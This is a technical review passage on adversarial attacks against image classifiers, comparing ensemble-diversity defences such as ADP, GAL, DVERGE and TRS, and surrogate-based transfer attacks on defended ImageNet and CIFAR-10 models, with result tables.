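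Designers have continued to build ensembles whose members all derive from a single model. *Countering Adversarial Examples Combining Input Transformation and Noisy Training* (2021) changes JPEG's rounding to suit neural networks, fine-tunes one pre-trained model at several compression levels, and takes a majority vote. The case against this approach still seems to rest mainly on the 2019 comparison, a workshop paper that tested one ensemble of each kind.

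### An attacker who sees the logits

None of the attackers on SHIELD could send trial images to the target. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) uses "gray-box" to mean almost the opposite. Its attacker can submit images and read the logits, but doesn't know the weights, the training data or, in the main experiments, that there is a defence. In the scheme of Suya and colleagues, this would be a black-box attack with scores for every class.

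The attack trains a substitute, which is a surrogate built to imitate the target:

1. The attacker takes the pictures to be altered and makes many copies with different amounts of random noise.
2. The target classifies each copy, and the attacker records the logits.
3. The attacker trains an ordinary network to reproduce them by minimising $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|z_S(x_i+r_i)-z_T(x_i+r_i)\|^2$, where $r_i$ is the noise and $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the logits of the substitute and the target.
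4. The attacker runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute and checks at every iteration whether the picture fools the target.

With the noise, the substitute learns how the target's outputs change around each image, which is the information a gradient would give. The attacker gets this information even if the target contains steps that have no gradient. On an undefended MNIST network, the perturbations in 100 adversarial examples made this way had an average Euclidean length of 1.57, compared with 3.10 without the noise and 1.25 with full knowledge of the network.

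The most relevant test used a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training. The attacks set the perturbation size differently, so the table gives both their success and the average length of their perturbations.

| Attack | What the target reveals | Success, percent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic substitutes, four together | logits | 100 | 2.79 |
| Stochastic substitutes, one at a time | logits | 96 to 99 | 3.45 to 3.54 |
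| Substitute trained on the target's answers, FGSM | label only | 7 | 3.40 |
| The same, with much larger changes | label only | 69 | 13.12 |
| Four standard models trained independently | nothing | 4 | 2.01 |
| The same, with larger changes | nothing | 39 | 7.47 |

Access to the logits helped the attacker far more than four independent surrogates did. The 100 percent success rate needs careful interpretation, however, because the attack had no fixed limit on perturbation size. A perturbation of length 2.79 corresponds to a typical change of about 13/255 per value, well above the customary limit of 8/255 for this dataset. The attacker also needed many queries. Training each of the four substitutes on eight noisy copies of the 10,000 test images took 320,000 queries in total, and checking the attack took more.

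A defence that removes noise can weaken the method. Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, so noisy copies of a picture become nearly identical and yield almost the same logits. Against Defense-GAN, the attack succeeded on 12 of 15 pictures and took about two and a half minutes for each. SHIELD's compression might have a similar effect. SHIELD also returns the result of a vote, so an attacker would see no logits unless the defender revealed them. *Stochastic Substitute Training* tested the attack only on single classifiers, so how well it works on an ensemble is an open question.

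### A hundred networks with the same architecture

Sharma tested the opposite extreme from SHIELD, an ensemble of 100 networks that share an architecture and training data (CIFAR-10) but start from different random weights. The networks vote, and the attacker knows their architecture but not their weights. Sharma doesn't name the attack used against the vote, but the paper's gray-box experiments use a very small perturbation limit, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

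| Passes through the training data | One network, no attack | Vote, no attack | One network, attacked | Vote, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 73.7 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 88.7 | 64.3 | 72.0 |
| 30 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

Almost all of the accuracy that voting adds under attack is the ordinary benefit of voting, although Sharma concludes that different starting weights can protect the ensemble effectively. The vote of 100 networks raised accuracy by 7.3 points without an attack and by 7.7 points under attack after ten passes. The attack destroyed 21 percent of the average network's correct answers and 19 percent of the vote's.

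Longer training made the ensemble more accurate on unaltered pictures and less accurate on attacked ones. Sharma suggests that networks with different starting points end up similar if they train for long enough, and therefore chose to stop after ten passes. The figures are consistent with this, because the benefit of voting shrank with training, falling to 5.2 points on unaltered pictures and 5.7 points on attacked ones after 30 passes.

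## Does making the members of an ensemble differ stop transfer?

Sharma's hundred networks had different starting weights, but nothing in their training encouraged them to differ in ways that would hinder an attacker. Several groups have therefore added a penalty for similarity to the training loss, so that a change that fools one member is less likely to fool the others. In general form, the procedure trains all $N$ members together and lowers

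$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}(F_i(x),y)+R(F_1,\dots,F_N;x,y)$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the prediction of member $i$, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $R$ is the penalty. *TRS* (2021) describes the penalties of three earlier methods, ADP, GAL and DVERGE, and proposes a fourth, also called TRS.

### Four penalties

Pang and colleagues proposed ADP ("adaptive diversity promoting") in 2019. It spreads out the members' predictions for the wrong classes:

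$$R_{\text{ADP}}=-\alpha H(\bar p)-\beta\log V^2$$

The entropy $H(\bar p)$ is higher when the averaged prediction spreads its probability over more classes. $V$ is the volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities, each scaled to length 1. For two members, $V^2=1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between their vectors.

Suppose the picture shows a cat. If both members put all their remaining probability on "dog", $c$ is 1, $V^2$ is 0 and the penalty is infinite. If one puts it all on "dog" and the other on "fox", $c$ is 0 and this part of the penalty disappears. Both members still choose "cat", but their second choices differ, so it should be harder for an attack to push them towards the same wrong answer. However, ADP constrains only the predictions on training pictures, not how they change when somebody alters a picture.

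GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed the same year, acts on the gradients instead. If $g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s loss with respect to the picture, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{GAL}}=\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i,g_j)\big)$$

The exponential puts the most pressure on the most similar pair. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the pair with cosine 0.9 receives 53 percent of the pressure and each of the other two pairs receives 24 percent.

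GAL's penalty also keeps falling as the cosine between two members' gradients drops below zero, and it is lowest when the gradients are exactly opposite. At that point, a small step that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. If the two gradients also have the same length, they sum to zero and an attack on the summed loss has no direction to follow, which is another way to mask gradients. An attacker can avoid this by giving the members unequal weights. MORA, an attack published in 2022, reweights the members while it runs.

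DVERGE (Yang and colleagues, 2020) separates the non-robust features that the members rely on. With a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, one round works like this:

1. The procedure alters the cat picture until an inner layer of member $j$ responds to it much as it responds to the dog. The changes stay within 0.07, or about 18/255.
2. It shows the altered picture to another member $i$ and trains that member to answer "cat".
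3. It repeats this for every pair of members and many pairs of pictures.

Each member $i$ therefore lowers

$$\sum_{j\neq i} L_{\text{CE}}\big(F_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

where $x'_j$ is the picture altered to mislead member $j$ and $y_s$ is its true label. Unlike the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, DVERGE keeps the right labels, so member $i$ learns to ignore the features that mislead member $j$. This is close to adversarial training, except that the attacks come from the other members.

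TRS, short for "transferability reduced smooth", has a penalty with two parts for each pair of members, which it averages over all pairs:

$$R_{ij}=\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_i,g_j)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\|\nabla L_i(\hat x)\|+\|\nabla L_j(\hat x)\|\Big)$$

The absolute value removes GAL's reward for opposite gradients and makes perpendicular ones the goal. The other part uses a short PGD search to look for the point near each training image where the two members' gradients are largest, and training then shrinks the gradients there. Smaller gradients throughout a neighbourhood tend to make the loss smoother.

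### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Even perpendicular gradients give limited protection. If $N$ members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the average gradient has a cosine of $1/\sqrt N$ with each of them. With three members the cosine is 0.58, so if a step aimed at one member alone would raise its loss by 5, a step of the same size aimed at all three can raise each member's loss by 2.9. An attacker who only has to win a majority vote can target two of the three members and raise the loss of each by 3.5. Reducing the cosine to 0.1 would take 100 members with perpendicular gradients.

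The same limit applies to an outside surrogate, because the squared cosines between its gradient and the members' perpendicular gradients add up to at most 1. Making the gradients perpendicular therefore divides the damage among the members, but it doesn't make each gradient smaller.

Gradient cosines also describe only the gradients at the original picture. Suppose two members have perpendicular gradients of length 10 there, and the attacker moves a distance of 0.5 along member 1's gradient. If member 2's gradient turns to point the same way after a distance of 0.1, member 2's loss rises by 4 over the rest of the step. The attack transfers even though the defender measured a cosine of 0.

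Smoothness limits such turns. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by no more than $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla L(x_1,y)-\nabla L(x_2,y)\|\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

If $\beta$ is 5 in the example, member 2's loss can rise by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.6, while member 1's loss rises by at least 4.4.

*TRS* turns this reasoning into an upper bound on transfer. Take two models $F$ and $G$ and a targeted attack whose change has a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that both models classify the original picture correctly and both return the attacker's label for the altered one is at most

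$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\dfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator adds up the two models' average losses on unaltered pictures. $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on any unaltered picture, $B$ is the greatest gradient length, and $\overline S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients for any picture and label.

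An example with invented numbers shows which terms matter. Let each average loss be 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ be 4, $\varepsilon$ be 0.5, and both $B$ and $\beta$ be 2. If the two models' gradients always point the same way, the bound is 13.3 percent. If they are always perpendicular, the bound is still 11.2 percent, because the factor in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71 when the cosine falls from 1 to 0. Keeping the gradients pointing the same way but halving their length lowers the bound to 8 percent.

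The bound rarely applies to undefended networks. If the gradient length is 10 and everything else is as before, even models with perpendicular gradients would need $\ell_{\min}$ above 9 for the bound to apply. Neither model could then give the attacker's label a probability above about 0.0001 on any unaltered picture.

There is also a lower bound, which has the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$$

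where $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the attack and the two models separately. It rises with similarity, as one would expect. But setting the two models equal in the full formula makes $C$ zero or negative, so the bound gives no information in the one case where transfer is certain. Both bounds are more useful as a reason to smooth the members than as estimates of how often attacks transfer.

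### What the penalties achieved on CIFAR-10

*TRS* compares the four methods by training each with ResNet-20 members, so the results below are not those published in the ADP, GAL and DVERGE papers. The white-box attack is untargeted PGD with 1,000 steps.

For the transfer attack, the attacker has three ordinary ensembles, with three, five and eight members, and makes 18 attempts on each picture, of which only one needs to succeed. The limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 correspond to about 2.5, 5, 8 and 13 out of 255. All figures except the training times are accuracy in percent.

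| Ensemble | No attack | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 | Transfer, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.05 | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | not given | not given | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not given |
| ADP | 91.6 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 74.6 | 39.1 | 11.3 | 8 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 35.7 | 8.8 | 83.3 | 49.8 | 14.4 | 19 |
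| TRS | 86.7 | 50.2 | 14.5 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 45.5 | 72 |

The penalties on gradients and features reduce transfer from standard surrogate models. GAL is the clearest case, because it kept 39 percent accuracy against transfer attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.03 but almost none against a white-box attack with a smaller limit of 0.02. However, an attacker who guessed the defence could train surrogates with the same penalty. In the SHIELD tests, attackers who accounted for the defence did considerably more damage.

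ADP's result depends on how long the attack runs. At a limit of 0.01, it kept 9.0 percent accuracy after 50 PGD steps, 3.5 percent after 500 and 2.9 percent after 1,000. The original evaluation used fewer steps and reported higher robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) had already exposed this problem by running the attack for more steps. The accuracy of DVERGE and TRS hardly changed between 50 and 1,000 steps, so a lack of steps doesn't explain their results. Both could still be vulnerable to a different kind of attack.

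TRS's lead over DVERGE also varies with the test. At 0.05, it led by 31 points when the attacker had 18 attempts, but by only 10 to 13 points against three more elaborate transfer attacks, each computed on one ensemble of three networks. Under FGSM at 0.02, DVERGE led by 63.8 percent to 44.2. *TRS* attributes DVERGE's advantage under FGSM to its resemblance to adversarial training, which protects mainly against changes along the gradient, while smoothing protects the whole neighbourhood of the input.

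### Most of the gain comes from smoothing

Removing parts of the TRS penalty shows what each part contributes. These results give accuracy in percent under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, with 50 steps for PGD.

| Penalty | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similarity, and gradient size at the training picture | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Smoothing over the neighbourhood only | not given | not given | 13.8 |
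| Similarity and smoothing (TRS) | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The ensemble trained only for low similarity kept 56 percent accuracy against FGSM, which takes one large step, but none against PGD, which took many small steps with half the perturbation limit. One would expect this if the gradient changes direction quickly as the image changes. FGSM would fail because the gradient at the original image points in an unhelpful direction, while PGD would succeed because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Such a large gap is also a warning sign of masked gradients.

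Against PGD at a limit of 0.02, smoothing alone gave 13.8 percent accuracy, and the similarity penalty added only 1.3 points. On MNIST at a limit of 0.15, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 80.7 to 85.1 percent. The penalty helped more against the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0 to 58.1 percent. Against strong attacks with a fixed limit, most of the protection comes from making each member harder to fool, which can also benefit a single network, although *TRS* calls both smoothing and the similarity penalty critical.

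A more direct test of diversity starts with members that already have adversarial training. The same researchers trained an ensemble of three such members on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, then another with the TRS penalty added. They measured the share of correct answers that survived the attack. The figures in the last row are approximate because they come from dividing TRS's accuracy under attack by its accuracy without one.

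| Ensemble | White-box PGD, 0.02 | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76.1 | 93.9 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial training and TRS | 76.6 | 94.9 | 89.9 |
| TRS alone | about 17 | about 76 | about 52 |

Adversarial training did far more than TRS against both kinds of attack. Adding TRS to it gained at most one point in these tests, and 2.3 points against white-box PGD at 0.01. On MNIST, however, at a transfer limit of 0.40, twice the limit used in training, the ensemble with adversarial training alone kept 8.1 percent of its correct answers, while the one with both kept 98.5 percent. TRS may therefore help when attackers exceed the training limit, but on CIFAR-10 it added only half a point at 0.07, which is more than twice the training limit.

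### Attackers who learn from the defence's answers

The surrogates in those transfer tests were trained without access to the target. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) also gave the attacker a share of the defender's training images and let it query the defence for labels. They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

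The attacker discards the original labels, uses the defence to label the pictures again, and trains a small network on the new labels. The attacker then alters each picture slightly, in a direction to which the small network's output is sensitive, and adds the altered copies to the collection. The defence labels the larger collection and the attacker trains the network again. Over four rounds of training, 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures grow to 400,000, while an attacker who starts with 1 percent of the data needs labels for only 4,000. The trained network serves as the surrogate for six standard attacks.

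Two of the nine defences use ensembles in opposite ways. ADP, with three members, averages their predictions. In Buffer Zones, each member applies a different secret but fixed transformation to the image, and the defence rejects the image unless all members agree on a label. A rejected adversarial example counts as a success for the defender.

The table gives the percentage of untargeted MI-FGSM attacks that failed on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues don't give a perturbation limit with these percentages, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the defences with each other.

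| What the attacker has | No defence | ADP | Buffer Zones, two members | Buffer Zones, eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the defence, 1% of the training data | 79.3 | 73.1 | 89.6 | 99.3 |
| Labels from the defence, 25% | 59.7 | 41.2 | 82.8 | 97.1 |
| Labels from the defence, 50% | 42.6 | 22.7 | 74.2 | 94.7 |
| Labels from the defence, 75% | 39.2 | 17.6 | 73.6 | 94.2 |
| Labels from the defence, 100% | 25.9 | 14.7 | 75.2 | 92.6 |
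| All the training data with its original labels, no queries | 38.4 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 89.2 |

ADP did worse than a single undefended network whenever the attacker could query it for labels, even though it was slightly more accurate on clean images (94.3 percent against 92.8). Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation. Without queries, ADP and the undefended network did equally well (last row), so the attacker's surrogate may have learned more from ADP's labels than from a single network's. On Fashion-MNIST, when the attacker had all the training data and labels from the defence, ADP was within a percentage point of the undefended network, which resisted only 11.1 percent of attacks.

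Buffer Zones reports the reverse pattern, in which an attacker with all the data did better by using the original labels than by querying the defence. A rejected picture gives the attacker no usable label, so rejection also leaves less data for training the surrogate. On Fashion-MNIST, the eight-member version resisted 92.0 percent of attacks by an attacker who had all the data and labelled it by querying the defence.

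These results depend heavily on how rejections are counted. Rejecting a picture counts as a success if the picture is adversarial and as an error if it is unaltered, so a defence that rejected everything would resist every attack but label no pictures. With eight members, Buffer Zones resisted 92.6 percent of attacks but correctly labelled only 75.7 percent of unaltered pictures, 17 points less than the undefended network. The two-member version lost only 7.7 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and still improved resistance by 49 points against the attacker with the most resources.

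Mahmood and van Dijk also helped design Buffer Zones, and the evaluation follows the attack procedure from their paper on that defence. The attacker never learns the secret transformations and always trains the same small network. A larger pre-trained surrogate, or one that included guesses at the transformations, might do better, as similar guesses did against earlier defences.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved resistance by less than 25 percentage points. The exceptions were Buffer Zones on both datasets, a statistical detector called The Odds are Odd on CIFAR-10, and a set of random image transformations on Fashion-MNIST. Under MI-FGSM with all the data, the third multi-model defence, an ensemble whose members each predict part of an error-correcting code, was 3 points worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and 7 points better on Fashion-MNIST. Buffer Zones was therefore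 the only ensemble to improve much, but it could also decline to classify an input, and its members received differently transformed images, so its improvement is hard to attribute to diversity alone.

### Diverse ensembles against a single robust model

A defender with a fixed budget could train one network well instead of training several diverse ones. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, compared the two options under attacks from 24 public pre-trained models, half of them standard and half trained for robustness. They combined these surrogates with 11 attack methods and reported each defence's accuracy under the combination that lowered it most. Both kinds of ensemble used adversarial training as well as their diversity penalty. The single model was the best on RobustBench with a given architecture. The figures are accuracy in percent under untargeted attacks.

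| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the single model was the most robust of the three, although both ensembles were slightly more accurate without an attack. Under attack, TRS was within about two points of the single model, and DVERGE was nine points behind it. On CIFAR-100, TRS was 6.3 points ahead of the single model under attack and 4.9 points behind without one. DVERGE was only 6.3 percent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-100 images because it was developed for CIFAR-10 and is difficult to train on other datasets. Its 2.1 percent accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence about the effect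 of diversity.

The comparison doesn't isolate diversity either. The single models came from 2022, a year or two after the ensemble methods, and used newer training recipes. A fair test would give the same recipe to one network, to several ordinary networks and to several diverse ones, with equal computation for each. The nearest thing to it is the experiment that added TRS to three adversarially trained members, where diversity gained very little on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is the best evidence in its favour, and it would be worth finding out whether it survives against a newer single model. (PubDef itself, a single network trained on attacks from public models, did better than all three on both datasets.)

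Training for diversity can also be slow. On one graphics card, TRS took 1,292 seconds for each pass through CIFAR-10, about 39 times as long as ADP and nearly four times as long as DVERGE. TRS's penalty covers every pair of members, so going from three members to eight raises the number of pairs from 3 to 28. Sitawarin and colleagues left TRS and DVERGE out of their ImageNet tests because training them would have taken too much computation.

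A version of TRS that needs less compute replaces the six-step search for large gradients with a single step. On MNIST at a limit of 0.15, this reduced white-box accuracy under PGD from 85.1 to 70.1 percent, still well above DVERGE's 28.8. Increasing the search from six steps to 20 added only 0.4 points.

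## Which public pre-trained models make the best surrogates against a defended target?

Anyone can download a standard ImageNet classifier, and defended models are almost as easy to get. RobustBench alone supplied researchers with 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. An attacker without access to the target must therefore choose which kind to use as a surrogate. Most tests of transfer attacks have used standard models, and recent comparisons suggest that this made defended targets look safer than they are.

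### Standard surrogates against defended targets

Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses. Their first experiment compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one under 13 attacks. Nine were pure transfer attacks that used a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, including MI-FGSM and LGV. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the checkpoints saved during that training.

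Two other attacks combine surrogates with queries. BASES attacks ten standard models together and adjusts how much weight each gets after each of about 20 queries to the target. TREMBA uses four standard models to train a network that generates perturbations, then searches among its outputs with about 4,000 queries. The last two attacks, Square and SignFlip, use up to 1,000 queries and no surrogate. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

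On the standard ResNet-50, LGV and TREMBA each succeeded about 90 percent of the time and BASES 81 percent. On the adversarially trained one, Square had the highest success rate, at 16 percent. TREMBA had the highest rate among surrogate-based attacks, at 3.6 percent.

The second experiment used nine defended models from RobustBench as targets, again with standard surrogates. All figures in this table are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack with full knowledge of the model, and the other figures are success rates.

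| Target | Robust accuracy | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 25.32 | 1.28 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 34.96 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarial training | 38.14 | 1.34 | 2.58 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 15.09 |
| ViT-S with convolutional first layers | 48.08 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.54 | not given |
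| ConvNeXt-B, extended recipe | 55.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B, extended recipe | 56.16 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt-L, extended recipe | 58.48 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 8.56 |
| MixedNUTS, a defended and a standard model | 58.50 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.77 | 2.94 | not given |
| Swin-L, extended recipe | 59.56 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 8.65 |

Models that resist AutoAttack better mostly resist these attacks better too, but the benefit levels off among the four models with the extended recipe. Doubling the size of those models slightly lowered AutoAttack's success rate and had no consistent effect on that of the other attacks.

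Djilani and colleagues conclude that large-scale data augmentation is the best defence against black-box attacks. Their comparison can't establish this, because the recipe with augmentation also includes pre-training on a large dataset, regularisation and weight averaging, and was used to train much larger networks than plain adversarial training was.

Giving the attacker more computation changed little. With four times the usual computation and a perturbation limit of 4/255, TREMBA's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 5.2 percent, and BASES stayed below 3 percent. Raising the limit to 16/255 helped more, with success rates of 33 percent for TREMBA and 10 to 16 percent for the other surrogate-based attacks.

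Several figures in the paper are mismatched or inconsistent. To show the effect of adversarial training, the paper reports that LGV's success rate falls from 87.39 to 2.17 percent, but the first number is for a ResNet-50 and the second for a ResNet-18. For two ResNet-50s, the detailed results give 90.11 and 1.33 percent, although another table lists the second figure as 2.92. The success rate of the ADMIX attack on the standard ResNet-50 is 99.95 percent in one table and 77.90 in another. The lower figure is more plausible, since ADMIX reached only 93.04 percent at twice the perturbation limit.

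Square's result on the standard model is also unclear. The paper reports 79 percent success at 4/255, but elsewhere gives the same figure for 16/255 with twice the queries. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, because the gap between standard and defended targets is so large.

### The standard model inside MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS is an exception to the pattern in the table. It ranks second on robust accuracy, but seven of the 12 surrogate-based attacks in the second experiment fooled it more often than they fooled any of the three models with plain adversarial training.

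The method, described in *MixedNUTS* (2024), combines a defended model with a more accurate standard one, without further training. It averages their probabilities with a weight $\alpha$ of more than one half on the defended model:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(y=k\mid x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{def}}(y=k\mid x)$$

The combination relies on the defended model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Before averaging, a transformation with three tunable parameters adjusts the logits to increase this difference in confidence. In this invented example, the image shows a cat and $\alpha$ is 0.55.

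| Situation | Standard model: cat, dog | Defended model: cat, dog | Mixture: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack; the defended model is wrong but unsure | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.50 | **0.63**, 0.28 |
| Standard model fooled; the defended model is right and sure | 0.01, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.01 | **0.54**, 0.45 |
| Standard model fooled; the defended model is right but unsure | 0.01, 0.98 | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.33, **0.52** |

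The first situation explains why the mixture is accurate on unaltered pictures, and the second explains why it is robust. On ImageNet, the mixture classified 81.48 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and had 58.50 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. The third situation is its weakness, because an attacker who has fooled only the standard model can succeed whenever the defended model has low confidence.

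Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on standard surrogates transfer to MixedNUTS because those surrogates resemble the standard model inside it. A comparison with a defended Swin-L supports this. BASES succeeded 1.26 percent of the time against Swin-L alone and 4.77 percent against MixedNUTS, while MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 0.56 to 2.03 percent. MixedNUTS combines a standard ConvNeXt V2 with a defended Swin-L, probably the same one, since subtracting that model's 197 million parameters from the mixture's 394 million leaves about the right number for the ConvNeXt V2.

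Some of these successes may leave the defender no worse off than using Swin-L alone. In the first situation above, the standard model corrects a mistake by the defended one. An attack that fools the standard model undoes this correction and counts as a success, but the defended model alone would also have been wrong. The success rates are also low in absolute terms, and a standard model would have done far worse.

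### Changing the surrogate

Djilani and colleagues then generated the attacks using defended surrogates. For single-surrogate attacks, they compared a standard WideResNet-101-2 with a defended version of the same architecture. For BASES and TREMBA, they also used the defended Swin-B from the previous table. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent at 4/255, first with standard surrogates and then with defended ones. The last column gives the average change over 11 attacks, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

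| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES | TREMBA | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 51.62 → 15.96 | 87.39 → 81.34 | 81.08 → 17.94 | 89.56 → 67.54 | −35.2 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 0.98 → 12.44 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 4.06 → 10.58 | +9.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, extended recipe | 0.60 → 9.67 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.47 → 4.94 | +6.7 |
| MixedNUTS | 2.00 → 7.59 | 2.57 → 4.90 | 4.77 → 11.77 | 2.94 → 5.33 | +4.0 |
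| Swin-L, extended recipe | 0.51 → 8.94 | 1.10 → 1.57 | 1.26 → 12.55 | 1.25 → 4.40 | +6.2 |

The average gain across the four defended targets was 6.46 points. The paper gives it as 6.49 in one place and 6.42 in another, and once calls 6.42 the largest gain, although the largest was 13 points. It also reports that defended surrogates increased success rates on the top models by a factor of up to 15, but one attack's success rate on ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.48 to 9.23 percent, a factor of 19.

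Djilani and colleagues are unimpressed by the final success rates and doubt that this kind of adaptation is suitable. However, by their measure, AutoAttack with full knowledge of Swin-L succeeded only 26 percent of the time, and BASES achieved nearly half that rate without seeing the weights. Changing the surrogate also made queries less important. MI-FGSM, which sends no queries before the real attempt, slightly outperformed Square with 1,000 queries on both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

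BASES may have benefited from its Swin-B surrogate's similarity to Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which came from the same research group and used the same training recipe. But this similarity can't explain most of the gain, because MI-FGSM improved nearly as much on Swin-L using a WideResNet from a different group.

Gradient alignment is a simpler explanation. Djilani and colleagues computed cosines between the models' loss gradients on 1,000 images and found that defended targets aligned better with defended surrogates than with standard ones, even when the architectures differed. The cosine determines how much of a small step's effect carries over to the target, so one would expect attacks built on defended surrogates to transfer better to defended targets.

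LGV is an exception that supports the pattern. It started from a defended surrogate but gained almost nothing on defended targets, because its extra training on ordinary images removed the surrogate's robustness. The ten copies tested after that training had no robust accuracy left, though LGV still fooled the standard target 81 percent of the time. Another attack, which makes copies of the same surrogate by randomly rescaling the network's skip connections, did gain on defended targets, and its copies kept 51.5 percent robust accuracy.

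The new results also test the explanation for MixedNUTS. With standard surrogates, all 11 attacks fooled MixedNUTS more often than they fooled Swin-L. With defended surrogates, eight of the 11 fooled it less often. Of the other three, one hardly fooled anything, and LGV and TREMBA were the only attacks that still fooled the standard ResNet-50 most of the time. MixedNUTS was therefore weaker than Swin-L mainly against attacks that work well on standard models.

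### The same comparison on 163 targets

Four defended targets and essentially one defended surrogate are a narrow basis for a general rule. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacks were untargeted and used RobustBench's perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

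The three defended surrogates for each dataset were the least robust, the median and the most robust models in RobustBench's ranking. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Dataset | Targets | Standard surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 standard | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
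| CIFAR-10 | 66 defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet | 68 standard | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet | 17 defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

The averages include some weak attacks that an attacker would not choose. VNI-FGSM, a refinement of MI-FGSM that smooths out variation between nearby gradients, was among the best against defended targets. Replacing the standard surrogate with the median defended one raised the accuracy loss from VNI-FGSM from 3.40 to 17.19 points on CIFAR-10, and from 1.67 to 8.07 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 change a fourfold increase, in the sense that the loss grew by about four times its original value, making it about five times as large.

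The ImageNet figures agree well with those of Djilani and colleagues, who also tested VNI-FGSM but on a separate collection of targets. Its average success against their four defended targets rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent when they switched to a defended surrogate. The two measures aren't identical, since one counts changed predictions and the other counts lost accuracy.

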